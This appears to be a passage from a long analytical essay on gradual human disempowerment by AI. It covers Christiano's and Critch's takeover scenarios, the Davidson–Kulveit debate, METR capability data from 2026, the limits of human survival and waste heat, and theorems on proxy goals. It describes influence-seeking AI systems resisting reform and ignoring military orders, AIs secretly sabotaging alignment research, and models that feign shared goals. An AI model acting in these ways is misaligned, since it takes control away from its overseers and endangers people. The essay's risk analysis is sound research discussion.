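The example leaves out elections, law and conscience. If voters still controlled the government, they could demand a share of the 90 and be far richer than before. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have benefited from the revenue. So a state's need for its workers is only one of the things that make it serve them, and the argument depends on whether the others would still work if that need disappeared.

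The fifth claim matters here because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying and advertising. This makes policies that favour replacement more likely, and those policies increase the companies' profits. A government that gets most of its revenue from the same companies has little reason to object. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay on how people react to the argument, Jan Kulveit compares the usual answers to a shell game. When told that the economy may no longer depend on them, people reply that the state will redistribute the wealth. When told that the state may not depend on them either, they appeal to culture and democratic values, and if culture is in doubt they go back to the economy or the state.

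That is a fair criticism of anyone who relies on one system to rescue another without checking what supports the first. But connected systems can also help one another recover. Citizens can use their money to defend their political rights, and use those rights to defend their incomes. Tom Davidson, the argument's most detailed critic, asked why the three systems, which start in good order, wouldn't keep one another that way. The fifth claim explains how a decline could speed up once under way, but it doesn't show that one would begin.

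### Why people might be unable to go back

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives an earlier account of how people could gradually lose control. It starts from the fact that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly and badly for other goals. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, or to raise someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. Over time, human reasoning about what sort of future to have would lose out to systems that pursue the measurable goals.

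At first people would notice the problems and correct them with better measures and new rules. As the systems grew more complex, people would need automated trial and error to design the corrections too. Millions of systems would then resist large reforms, because the reforms would worsen their measured results. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano suspects there may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

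The second half of his account adds systems that seek influence, which would make themselves useful for as long as that was the best way to gain more influence. Eventually people would depend so much on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could start a chain of failures. People could also lose control without visible destruction. Military leaders might find that automated forces ignored an order, and that every possible response depended on the same systems.

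In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano explained why such changes would become impossible to undo. People would have no other way of getting things done, and the system would be strong enough to stop them. By then, almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting AI systems, would oppose going back. One commenter on the 2019 essay warned that this scenario still involves force, since if the people who want to go back cannot win a fight, it is because AI systems control the weapons that matter.

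*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a similar process among firms. Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job. Those that hold back lose business, so the software spreads until it runs whole companies. Automated firms in mining, construction, power and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than firms run by people. Together they form a network, which Critch calls the production web, that can soon operate without any human input. It sells people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can easily show a court that it harms them. By the time people agree that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The web then uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

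He tells the story three times with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, the banks automate themselves (in the original, the firms bypass them) and governments demand detailed reports from the firms. Countries with strict rules then lose business to countries with loose ones and relax their own. Some citizens ask for a return to an economy run by people, but their government could only achieve this by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

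Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and gives the example of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. The push toward faster production is an optimization process in the sense used here, because it returns to its course after a disturbance. Shutting down one firm or fixing one AI system would not stop it, because another would take over the same role.

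A commenter asked why a firm whose AI served its shareholders faithfully would use its resources against their interests, since it could also automate, join the network and produce as efficiently as the rest. Competition explains why firms would remove people from their operations, but not why they would stop working for people. In Critch's account, they stop because their real goals are networks of parameters that no one can read, left over from training that rewarded productive behaviour. His production web therefore requires misaligned AI as well as competition. He recommends both giving each system strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure.

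### Whether aligned advisers would keep people in charge

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, makes the same objection to the whole gradual route. He thinks the most convincing versions either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding nearly all the power. He accepts that most people could lose their influence once states and firms no longer needed their work, but doubts that the last few dozen, the heads of the leading governments and AI companies, would lose theirs. If AI were aligned, these people could have truthful, superhuman AI advisers that would warn them if they were on course to lose control. They would be few enough to reach an agreement, and AI could help them check that everyone kept to it. Davidson guesses that a loss of power by all humans, with technical alignment solved, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration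 of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

He adds that slow change would give people time to study the problem and respond, and that having an aligned AI make decisions could be much better than leaving them to selfish and badly informed humans. He questions whether AI would stay slightly misaligned for long. Millions of AIs doing research, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people, would work on alignment for years. If they were aligned well enough to make progress, each generation would help align the next. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI.

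Kulveit replies that it depends on whose interests the AI is aligned with. He uses "aligned" in the ordinary sense of doing what the developer wants and settling conflicts between those wants tolerably well. An AI that runs a ministry might faithfully serve the ministry while the minister became a figurehead. He compares this to Britain, where the tax authority still acts in the king's name although the king has almost no say over taxes. If the government's AI systems obeyed a president personally, the country would be turning from a republic into a dictatorship, and officials and citizens would fight the change.

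Britain's monarchs knew they were losing power. As another commenter pointed out, Charles I was executed and Parliament drove out James II before later monarchs peacefully gave up their remaining powers. The British example shows that formal authority can survive long after real power has gone, but it doesn't show that rulers would fail to notice the loss.

One of Kulveit's co-authors argued that leaders might notice AI becoming the main influence and accept it anyway. A leader could take a bargain that made them rich and powerful for a hundred years and then gave their AI full control. Rivals who cared about the more distant future would have to match that advantage or lose their power sooner. Leaders who preferred to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously right.

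The two sides also disagree about money and culture. In an interview with David Duvenaud, another of the authors, Rob Wiblin raised the economic objection that if people own the AI systems, they will receive the profits and end up richer than ever. Duvenaud replied that such protections are a good idea and worth trying to set up. Kulveit answers that income collected in people's names does not necessarily give them any say in how it is used. In a similar passage of his essay, Christiano describes investors who own ever more valuable shares while their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect.

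Davidson expects people with money to decide which culture succeeds. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. Kulveit disagrees because culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces most of it can change what the audience will pay for. A commenter gave one reason to doubt that volume alone would be decisive. People have limited attention, so groups that produced 1% of the material might be able to make it as engaging as the other 99%.

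Much of this comes down to how expensive it is to keep people in control. Suppose two groups of firms start out equal in size, and the group that drops human review grows faster by a constant rate g per year. With continuous growth, its share of the total reaches 90% after

t = ln 9 / g ≈ 2.2 / g years.

If the gap is 1% a year, that takes about 220 years, and a modest tax on unsupervised firms could close the gap. At 10% it takes 22 years, and at 50% a little over four. Davidson's view is plausible if aligned advisers can do the checking cheaply. If only slow, costly checks by people provide real assurance, the gap could be large, and firms that skip the checks would quickly gain share from the rest.

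The advisers would also help only if people listened to them. Davidson made the strongest case he could for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty leading AI companies are spread across several rival powers. People gain an advantage over one another by handing control to slightly misaligned AI, and they adopt beliefs that justify doing so. Most of them choose assistants that flatter them and play down the danger. Truthful AI is still on sale, but people who don't use it see its warnings as an attack on their way of life. This seems the most believable form of the gradual route, because it doesn't require AI systems to conspire or leaders to be too foolish to see what is coming.

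If Davidson is right that a few people would more probably end up in charge, human planning would still be a dominant process, but AI would have made those few people's plans dominant over everyone else's. Premise 2 would then be false, but a dictatorship that AI made permanent could still be an existential catastrophe on the wider definition.

### How far displacement has gone by late 2026

The most direct way to measure displacement would be to compare how much of the world's output would stop if people did no work for a month with how much would stop if AI systems did none. The same comparison applies to tax collection, policing and news production. Nobody can run this experiment, but some statistics, such as the share of a state's revenue that comes from wages, can stand in for parts of it. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index that would track how much control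 people are losing, though he says this research is at an early stage. For now, the best figures cover what AI can do, how much it speeds up research and what is happening to employment.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time skilled people need to do the task. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when the longest was about five hours, she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and she already thought her forecast was much too low.

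The 95% confidence interval for that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had only estimated how long people would need for many of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The direction and speed of the trend are therefore much better established than any one model's score.

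The same proportional increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was therefore easier than it appeared, while the more recent gains are harder to dismiss.

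METR's latest update has longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

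Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from the same month, which found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A rough estimate of AI's share of the research follows from this. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the pace rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), so a doubling means that s is one half. The share would have to be larger if AI also took some time over its part. Judgement would still matter with 90% of the work automated, because research would go ten times as fast but its speed would depend on how quickly people did the last tenth.

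Employment has changed much less than AI's abilities. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. If AI is the cause in the United States and France, firms there seem to be hiring fewer beginners while keeping their existing staff. That is a very early step on the gradual route, and no large state is yet close to the second half of the tax example.

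There is less public evidence on whether people could stop the most capable systems. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models that have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. But people still build and maintain the chips, power stations and data centres that all these systems need. As of late 2026, there is strong evidence that AI could do much of the work on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and considerably weaker evidence for other tasks. People can mostly still take that work away from AI, though this will become harder as more things depend on it.

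### The case that institutions will set the pace

Some researchers would expect the gap between ability and employment. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies without becoming independent powers within them. They distinguish the invention of a method from its spread through the economy, which they argue takes decades longer in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the health records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, and they would not immediately trust a model because it was more intelligent.

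They also expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of supervising and directing AI. If so, people would remain part of the systems that matter even after they stopped doing most of the work. The gradual route requires this supervision to disappear or become a formality.

AI has improved quickly since then, and the argument has changed somewhat. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its rapid progress to continue, but they still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. For example, AI may find new drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, and have begun to test it. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. Like METR, they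 see a growing gap between tasks a computer can check and open-ended ones.

This is good evidence against a sudden loss of influence across the whole economy. It is weaker evidence against a slow loss, since Christiano and Kulveit both describe changes that institutions permit one at a time, often for sensible reasons. The institutions that slow AI down also face the pressures Critch describes. A country with careful drug trials may lose business to one with quicker approvals, and many people would welcome quicker approvals. Kapoor and his co-authors themselves want faster drug testing, because slow trials lead to deaths. Whether a bottleneck protects human control depends on why it is there. A rule that a person must approve a decision protects human control only while that person understands the decision and could refuse it.

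Delay is still valuable because, if AI takes thirty years to spread through governments and armies, people will see many small failures before they depend on it completely, and they will have time to build reliable checks. But institutions have much less control over AI research, where a company can test a new idea on its own computers without asking a hospital, a court or a customer. That research could produce a system with the technological autonomy that Critch and Krueger describe while most organizations were still deciding how to use earlier systems, and it would not need the rest of the economy to adopt it.

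## Estimate how much of what the Earth could become is survivable

If AI became dominant and people could not reverse it, their survival would depend partly on how many of the Earth's possible states the human body can tolerate. Premise 3 is that the body can tolerate few of them. Critch and Krueger defend the part about survival with what they call the human fragility argument.

People need oxygen, liquid water, complex digestible food, air and water free of many poisons, and suitable air pressure, temperature and radiation levels. Machines need much less, and already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars, where people can survive only if machines keep them alive. A prepotent AI's first changes to the Earth might do people no harm. But many kinds of change, if they kept building up and nobody could stop them, would eventually push one of these conditions outside the range people can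 survive, which would be fatal even if the others stayed within it.

The chance of extinction by at least one route may be high even if each route is unlikely. If seven conditions each had a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. At 20% each, it would be 79%. But the failures would probably not be independent, because a system built to keep people alive would protect all seven conditions, while one that ignored people would not deliberately protect any. If all seven always failed together, a 5% chance of each failing would mean only a 5% chance of any failing.

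Critch and Krueger limit their conclusion to a prepotent AI deployed without any effort to make it safe. They compare this to picking an arbitrary planet to live on, which would almost certainly be deadly. Real developers do not pick arbitrarily, so the risk depends on which systems they tend to build, which depends on how careful and well coordinated they are. Critch and Krueger don't estimate how much care would be enough. They mention both the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems should be expected to fail badly and research on organizations that have run dangerous systems for decades without an accident. They doubt that anyone needs to take the risk of deploying prepotent AI, since AI that is not prepotent could also be very useful.

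### What a body can stand

The limits below are approximate and apply to adults without special equipment.

| Condition | Normal level or need | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 21% of the air at sea level | The highest permanent town, at 5,100 metres, has the equivalent of 11%. Below about 6%, people pass out and die within minutes. |
| Heat and humidity | Wet-bulb temperatures seldom above 30 °C | In theory, 35 °C kills within about six hours. In tests, healthy young adults began to overheat at about 31 °C in humid air. |
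| Carbon dioxide | 0.04% of the air | 4% is immediately dangerous, and 10% causes unconsciousness within minutes. |
| Fresh water | 2 to 3 litres a day | Death usually follows within days without it. Seawater is too salty to replace it. |
| Food | 2,000 to 2,500 kilocalories a day | Death usually follows after one to two months without it. |

The wet-bulb temperature is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It is the lowest temperature to which evaporating water, including sweat, can cool a surface. When it reaches skin temperature, about 35 °C, sweating can no longer cool the body, even in the shade with a fan.

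Wheat and rice grow very poorly if carbon dioxide falls below about 0.015% of the air, so a machine that removed most of it could cause starvation even if the air were still safe to breathe.

Some of these conditions are much harder to disrupt than others. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the world's coal at 20.8 trillion tonnes. Burning all of it would use up only about 4% of the oxygen. It would raise carbon dioxide to about 0.7% of the atmosphere if the oceans absorbed none, which is above the usual workplace limit of 0.5% but far from deadly. The warming would be a bigger problem, reaching about 12 °C if each doubling of carbon dioxide adds 3 °C.

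### Waste heat

Machines could also heat the Earth without changing the air. Nearly all the energy they use ends up as heat, and the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to relate added heat to warming. In a slightly rearranged form,

H / P = (T / T₀)⁴ − 1,

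where P is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, H is the heat that technology adds, T₀ is the present average surface temperature, 288 kelvin (15 °C), and T is the new one.

Humanity uses about 633 exajoules of energy a year, or 20 terawatts. The Earth absorbs about 121,000 terawatts of sunlight. To warm the Earth by 10 °C, from 288 to 298 kelvin, technology would have to release heat equal to (298 / 288)⁴ − 1, or about 0.15, of that sunlight. This is about 18,000 terawatts, nearly 900 times what people use now. If energy use grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches M times its present level after ln M / ln(1 + g) years. The table applies these calculations to the thresholds Balbi and Lingam discuss and to the boiling point of water.

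| Warming | Possible effect | Multiple of present energy use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is fast | 520 | 275 | 24 |
| 10 °C | Heat stress in many species | 890 | 300 | 26 |
| 12 °C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 1,070 | 307 | 27 |
| 42 °C | The planet starts to lose its water to space | 4,400 | 369 | 32 |
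| 85 °C | The average surface reaches 100 °C | 11,000 | 409 | 35 |

Energy use grew by about 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024, so the 2.3% column roughly continues the past trend. Balbi and Lingam cite an older estimate of about 10 °C of warming in 350 years, which fits growth of just under 2%. The 30% column is far above any growth rate in the record. Economists often use that rate as the threshold for explosive growth in output, but energy use might not grow as fast as output.

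Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth's surface would boil in 67 years if humanity's energy use grew by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. Their equations start from a planet at 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth would have without a greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual surface temperature shortens the time to 62 years. A larger problem is that they apply AI's growth rate to all energy use from the first year. AI used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and growing 15% a year, it would take about forty years to reach today's total energy use. The boiling date would therefore be about a century away, if such growth could last that long. Nachtrieb and Smith list things that could slow it, including electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

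The balance is deliberately simplified, treating the planet as a single point and leaving out how a warmer climate changes its own clouds, ice and water vapour. For industrial regions in 2100, Balbi and Lingam's formula gives 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, so the real warming would probably be greater than the formula gives. However, the formula gives the temperature at which the Earth would eventually settle. The oceans would delay reaching it, and this delay matters more if growth is very fast.

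The source of the energy also matters. Fusion and fission release energy as heat that would otherwise have stayed in matter. Solar panels on the ground use sunlight that was already arriving, so they add heat only by absorbing light that the Earth would have reflected. With ideal panels, the extra heat is at most 30% of the power they produce, so 18,000 terawatts would warm the planet by about 3 °C instead of 10 °C. Those panels would cover a tenth of the Earth's surface. Real panels turn about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they would have to cover half the surface. That is more than all the land, so people might run out of farmland before they overheated.

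Machines could avoid the problem by working in space. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, note that several companies already plan data centres in orbit, where the heat would never reach the ground. An AI might build there to spare the climate, or just because launches were cheap. If it did not care about the climate, it might build on the ground first because that was quicker.

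In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional superintelligence called Sable keeps building fusion plants until their waste heat makes the Earth too hot for people but not for factories, and the oceans boil away, according to I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable does not intend the heat to harm anyone. Yudkowsky described the same danger on the podcast Hard Fork, where he said that "the humans get cooked in a very literal sense", according to Briefly's *Forget woke chatbots*. The story is an illustration, but *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, predicts more broadly that AI will most likely consume the Earth for resources.

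*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that fundamental physical limits are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century, because the economy is so far from them. The limits of the human body are much closer. The arithmetic therefore supports the claim that growth could continue well past the point where people could survive it, if it depended only on what machines can tolerate, but it gives no reason to think that anyone, human or AI, would want 900 times as much energy.

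### Survival outside the normal range

A world that cannot support eight billion people might still support a few million. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people are spread across very different places and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every group would fail to survive, even if the disaster is of unprecedented size.

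Refuges raise the amount of waste heat needed to cause extinction. Air cools by about 6.5 °C for each kilometre of height, so moving up two kilometres would roughly cancel 12 °C of warming. Highlands and polar regions could stay habitable even if most of today's cities did not. Billions might die because the remaining land could not feed them, but humanity would survive. At 42 °C of warming, there would be few or no such refuges. Extinction from heat alone would probably require several thousand times present energy use. That is much more than it would take to cause 10 °C of warming, but at 30% annual growth, energy use would reach that level only about six years later.

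People can also live in places that would kill an unprotected person. Crews have occupied the International Space Station continuously since 2000, and nuclear submarines stay underwater for months. But the station's food comes from Earth, and submarines restock at port. In 1991, eight people began a more demanding test by sealing themselves for two years inside Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona. They grew most of their food, but soil microbes used up oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. After sixteen months, oxygen had fallen to about 14% of the air, and the managers had to pump more in. With better engineering, people could probably build habitats that last much longer.

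Built habitats weaken the fragility argument most when change is slow. Three centuries would be ample time to develop them, but 26 years might not be enough. They would also need power, spare parts and a way to get rid of their own heat, and they would last only as long as the new optimizers did not interfere with these. Humanity might therefore survive even if unprotected people could not live outdoors, but people in shelters would depend much more on whatever controlled the rest of the planet.

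### From most states to the likely outcome

Even if humans could survive in few of the Earth's possible states, a deadly outcome wouldn't necessarily be likely, because the future isn't drawn at random from those states. Almost no arrangement of the Earth's atoms contains a living person or a working computer, so the continued operation of an AI system would rule out nearly all of them. The relevant states are those in which machines work, and humans could survive in a narrow but not vanishingly small range of these.

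Even with the same physics, the share of outcomes that people survive also depends on which outcomes are treated as equally likely. The following estimates assume that people can survive at most 10 °C of warming and that machines would never heat the surface past the boiling point of water. If every level of energy use up to that maximum is equally likely, people survive in about 8% of cases. If every temperature is equally likely, they survive in 12%. If each doubling of energy use is equally likely, so that use is as likely to end up between 20 and 40 terawatts as between 20,000 and 40,000, they survive in 73%.

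*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show that "random" has no definite meaning until someone says how the choice is made. In the paradox, a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random line across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is a third if they pick its two ends at random, a half if they pick its distance from the centre, and a quarter if they pick its midpoint.

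The most detailed criticism of such reasoning concerns the goals of AI systems rather than the state of the Earth. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) responds to the claim that training will probably produce AI systems that only pretend to share people's goals, because many more goals would lead a system to pretend than not. The paper shows that the same reasoning gives a false prediction about ordinary machine learning. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, and almost every function that fits the 992 gives wrong answers to nearly all the rest. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network would only memorise its examples, but it could also do sums it had not seen. Researchers can deliberately produce networks that memorise their examples and fail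 elsewhere, but normal training seldom does.

Critics replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and many different settings can carry out the same simple function. Suppose a program has 100 bits of memory. A rule for adding takes up 20 bits and leaves 80 free to hold anything, so 2⁸⁰ settings contain the rule. A table of memorised answers takes up 60 bits, so only 2⁴⁰ settings contain it. The rule is therefore about a trillion times as common as the table, and counting settings correctly predicts that the network learns to add.

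This reply rescues counting but gives up much of its force. Somebody first has to know which things the process picks with roughly equal chances, and that knowledge does most of the work. For the Earth, let n be the number of survivable states and m the number of deadly ones, and let a and b be the average probability that the process picks any one survivable or deadly state. Then

odds of survival = (n / m) × (a / b).

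Counting states gives only the first factor. If there are a million deadly states for each survivable one, and the process is equally likely to produce any of them, the odds are a million to one against survival. If the process is a million times as likely to produce each survivable state as each deadly one, the odds are even. That takes about 20 bits of optimization, which is not much for a process that aims at survivable states.

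Selection often favours rare things. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens counting arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could never find a working protein because so few of the possible ones work. In the discussion below the essay on Bertrand's paradox, its writer gives the example of legs. Hardly any of the possible DNA strings that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but real animals that intelligent usually have them because legs help them move around.

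A commenter answered that nearly every reasonable way of counting still leaves friendly AI goals as a tiny share, unless one builds the friendliness in. The writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, but agreed that counting provides some evidence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) attributes much the same reasoning to Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that only a vanishingly narrow set of the drives that training could produce would suit people. Finding out whether training selects for such drives requires evidence about AI systems rather than physiology.

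Counting possibilities works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance, but it fails for a coin that has come up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Nearly all possible guesses about the coin's bias are wrong, yet anyone who has seen the tosses can be confident that it is close to 60% heads. The physical version of premise 3 is most like the lottery for side effects, the features of the Earth that a process neither aims at nor depends on. The oxygen level might be a side effect for machines, since few of them need oxygen and it makes metal rust. Temperature is less clear, because computers run better when they are cool, so their owners would have some reason to limit the heat. But the owner of a factory that can run at 60 °C has no reason to limit the heat to 25 °C, so conditions that suit machines would suit people only by luck.

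## Test whether pursuing almost the right goal is enough

People would not have to rely on luck if the new optimizers aimed at the conditions people need. But nobody expects to describe human values perfectly, so it matters what sort of world an almost correct goal would produce. Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that such a world could be worthless. He imagined a mind with nearly every human value except boredom, which might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever. He claimed that several different omissions would be this bad, though not that every omission would be.

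How much harm a slightly wrong goal does depends on where it is wrong and how strongly something optimizes for it. The harm can be great, but in ordinary life it seems to be small. For example, parents with slightly wrong ideas about what makes children happy still tend to raise happy children.

### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better, but each one uses up limited resources, and each has a minimum. People give a robot a proxy goal, which stands in for what they want but includes only some of the attributes.

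Their Theorem 1 is that if the robot's changes settle at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by reducing it slightly and spending the freed resources on a named attribute, so the state would not be final.

One of their examples is a service that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of these four amounts, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose all four start at 4, for a total of 16. If the system uses the spare capacity first, revenue and engagement rise to about 5.8 each and the total reaches 19.7, close to the best possible total of 20. After that, the system can raise its score only by reducing variety and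 well-being. Revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, and variety and well-being at zero. The total falls to 14.1, which is less than at the start, so judging the system by its early results would be misleading.

Driving an attribute that the proxy omits to its minimum is not always bad for people. Suppose two attributes, x and y, share ten units of resources, so that x + y = 10, and the proxy counts only x. From an even split of (5, 5), the robot moves to (10, 0). If human value is the square root of xy, it falls from 5 to 0, because x is useless without some y. The same move raises human value from 7.5 to 10 if that value is x + y/2.

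Theorem 2 gives conditions under which people are certain to lose. For any level of value, the feasible states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. If some omitted attribute also has a low enough minimum, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes value below any chosen level.

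The requirement about bounded sets ignores the minimums, so the x + y/2 case fails it. If y could fall to −100, x could rise to 110, giving a value of 60, and value could keep rising without limit. The square-root case meets the requirement for every positive level of value, but the theorem strictly requires a measure of value with no lower limit, and a square root cannot go below zero. The minimum also affects how much value is lost. If y could not fall below 4, the robot would stop at (6, 4) and value would fall only from 5 to 4.9.

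Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, raises two objections to these conditions. They do not guarantee a loss in the world as it is, because the actual minimums may be high enough to prevent one. They also exclude every measure of value with a lower bound, although a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He replaces them with a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every possible state in which that attribute reaches its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds, Theorem 1 implies that pursuing the proxy to the end is worse than doing nothing.

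This condition separates the two cases correctly. With the square root, every state with no y is worse than (5, 5), while with x + y/2, the state (10, 0) is better. The condition also seems easy to accept for the things people need to survive. There is plenty of oxygen now, for example, and any world without it would be worse for us.

A system may not drive such things to their minimum. Theorem 1 assumes that every attribute competes with every other for resources, and that the robot takes every gain, however small. But a system could leave some of what people value alone while sacrificing almost nothing. It might never use those things up, or might stop long before its changes settled. Neth notes that the result concerns only the long run and doesn't specify how long that is.

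### Weighing things wrongly

He also objects that leaving things out is only one way for a proxy to be wrong. People might use a quantity they don't care about because it usually accompanies one they do, as when a university department counts publications to measure its research. Theorem 1 covers this case too, since its proof assumes only that the proxy increases with whatever it counts. A proxy might also include everything people value but combine it too simply, for example by adding up attributes without knowing how much each one matters.

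Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied goals that count every attribute people value as good but trade them off at different rates than people do. Such a goal always leads to a state where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. This gives some protection because it rules out pure waste, but people may like some of these states much less than others. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate even one of these states at or below some level, there is a goal of this kind that drives human value down to that level or lower. In their example, an AI system runs a restaurant with a goal that counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It might still cut the quality of the ingredients until nobody was satisfied, because it could then serve more meals.

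The mistake in the goal can be very small. Suppose again that x and y total ten units and human value is the square root of xy, but the robot's goal is to maximize 1.01x + y. This goal includes both attributes and weights them almost equally, but it scores 10.1 at (10, 0) and only 10.05 at (5, 5). The robot therefore gives up all of y, and human value falls to zero.

Getting the weights wrong does much less harm if the goal has the right form. A robot that maximized x⁰·⁶y⁰·⁴ would choose (6, 4), where human value is 4.9 out of a possible 5. Unlike the weighted sum, this goal makes each attribute matter more as it becomes scarce, so the robot has a reason to keep some of both. Something similar may explain why slightly mistaken parents do well. They may be wrong about how much music lessons matter, but they know that no amount of music makes up for a lack of food.

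### One wrong score

Cross and colleagues define an optimizer as a rule that takes a goal, starting probabilities for the states of the world and a level of power, and returns new probabilities. With no power, the probabilities stay the same, and more power never lowers the expected score on the goal. As power grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states with scores close to the maximum. Unlike Flint's definition, this one does not require the process to recover from disturbances.

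They call a goal catastrophic if every such optimizer, from every starting point, would eventually bring expected human value down to that of the worst state. Their first results concern a world with a finite number of states, which people rate from 0 to 1. The system's goal must agree with the human ratings on all but a small share of the states. Theorem 4.1 covers the case where people rate no state a perfect 1. A catastrophic goal is then possible if even one state may have the wrong score, because the worst state could have a score of 1.

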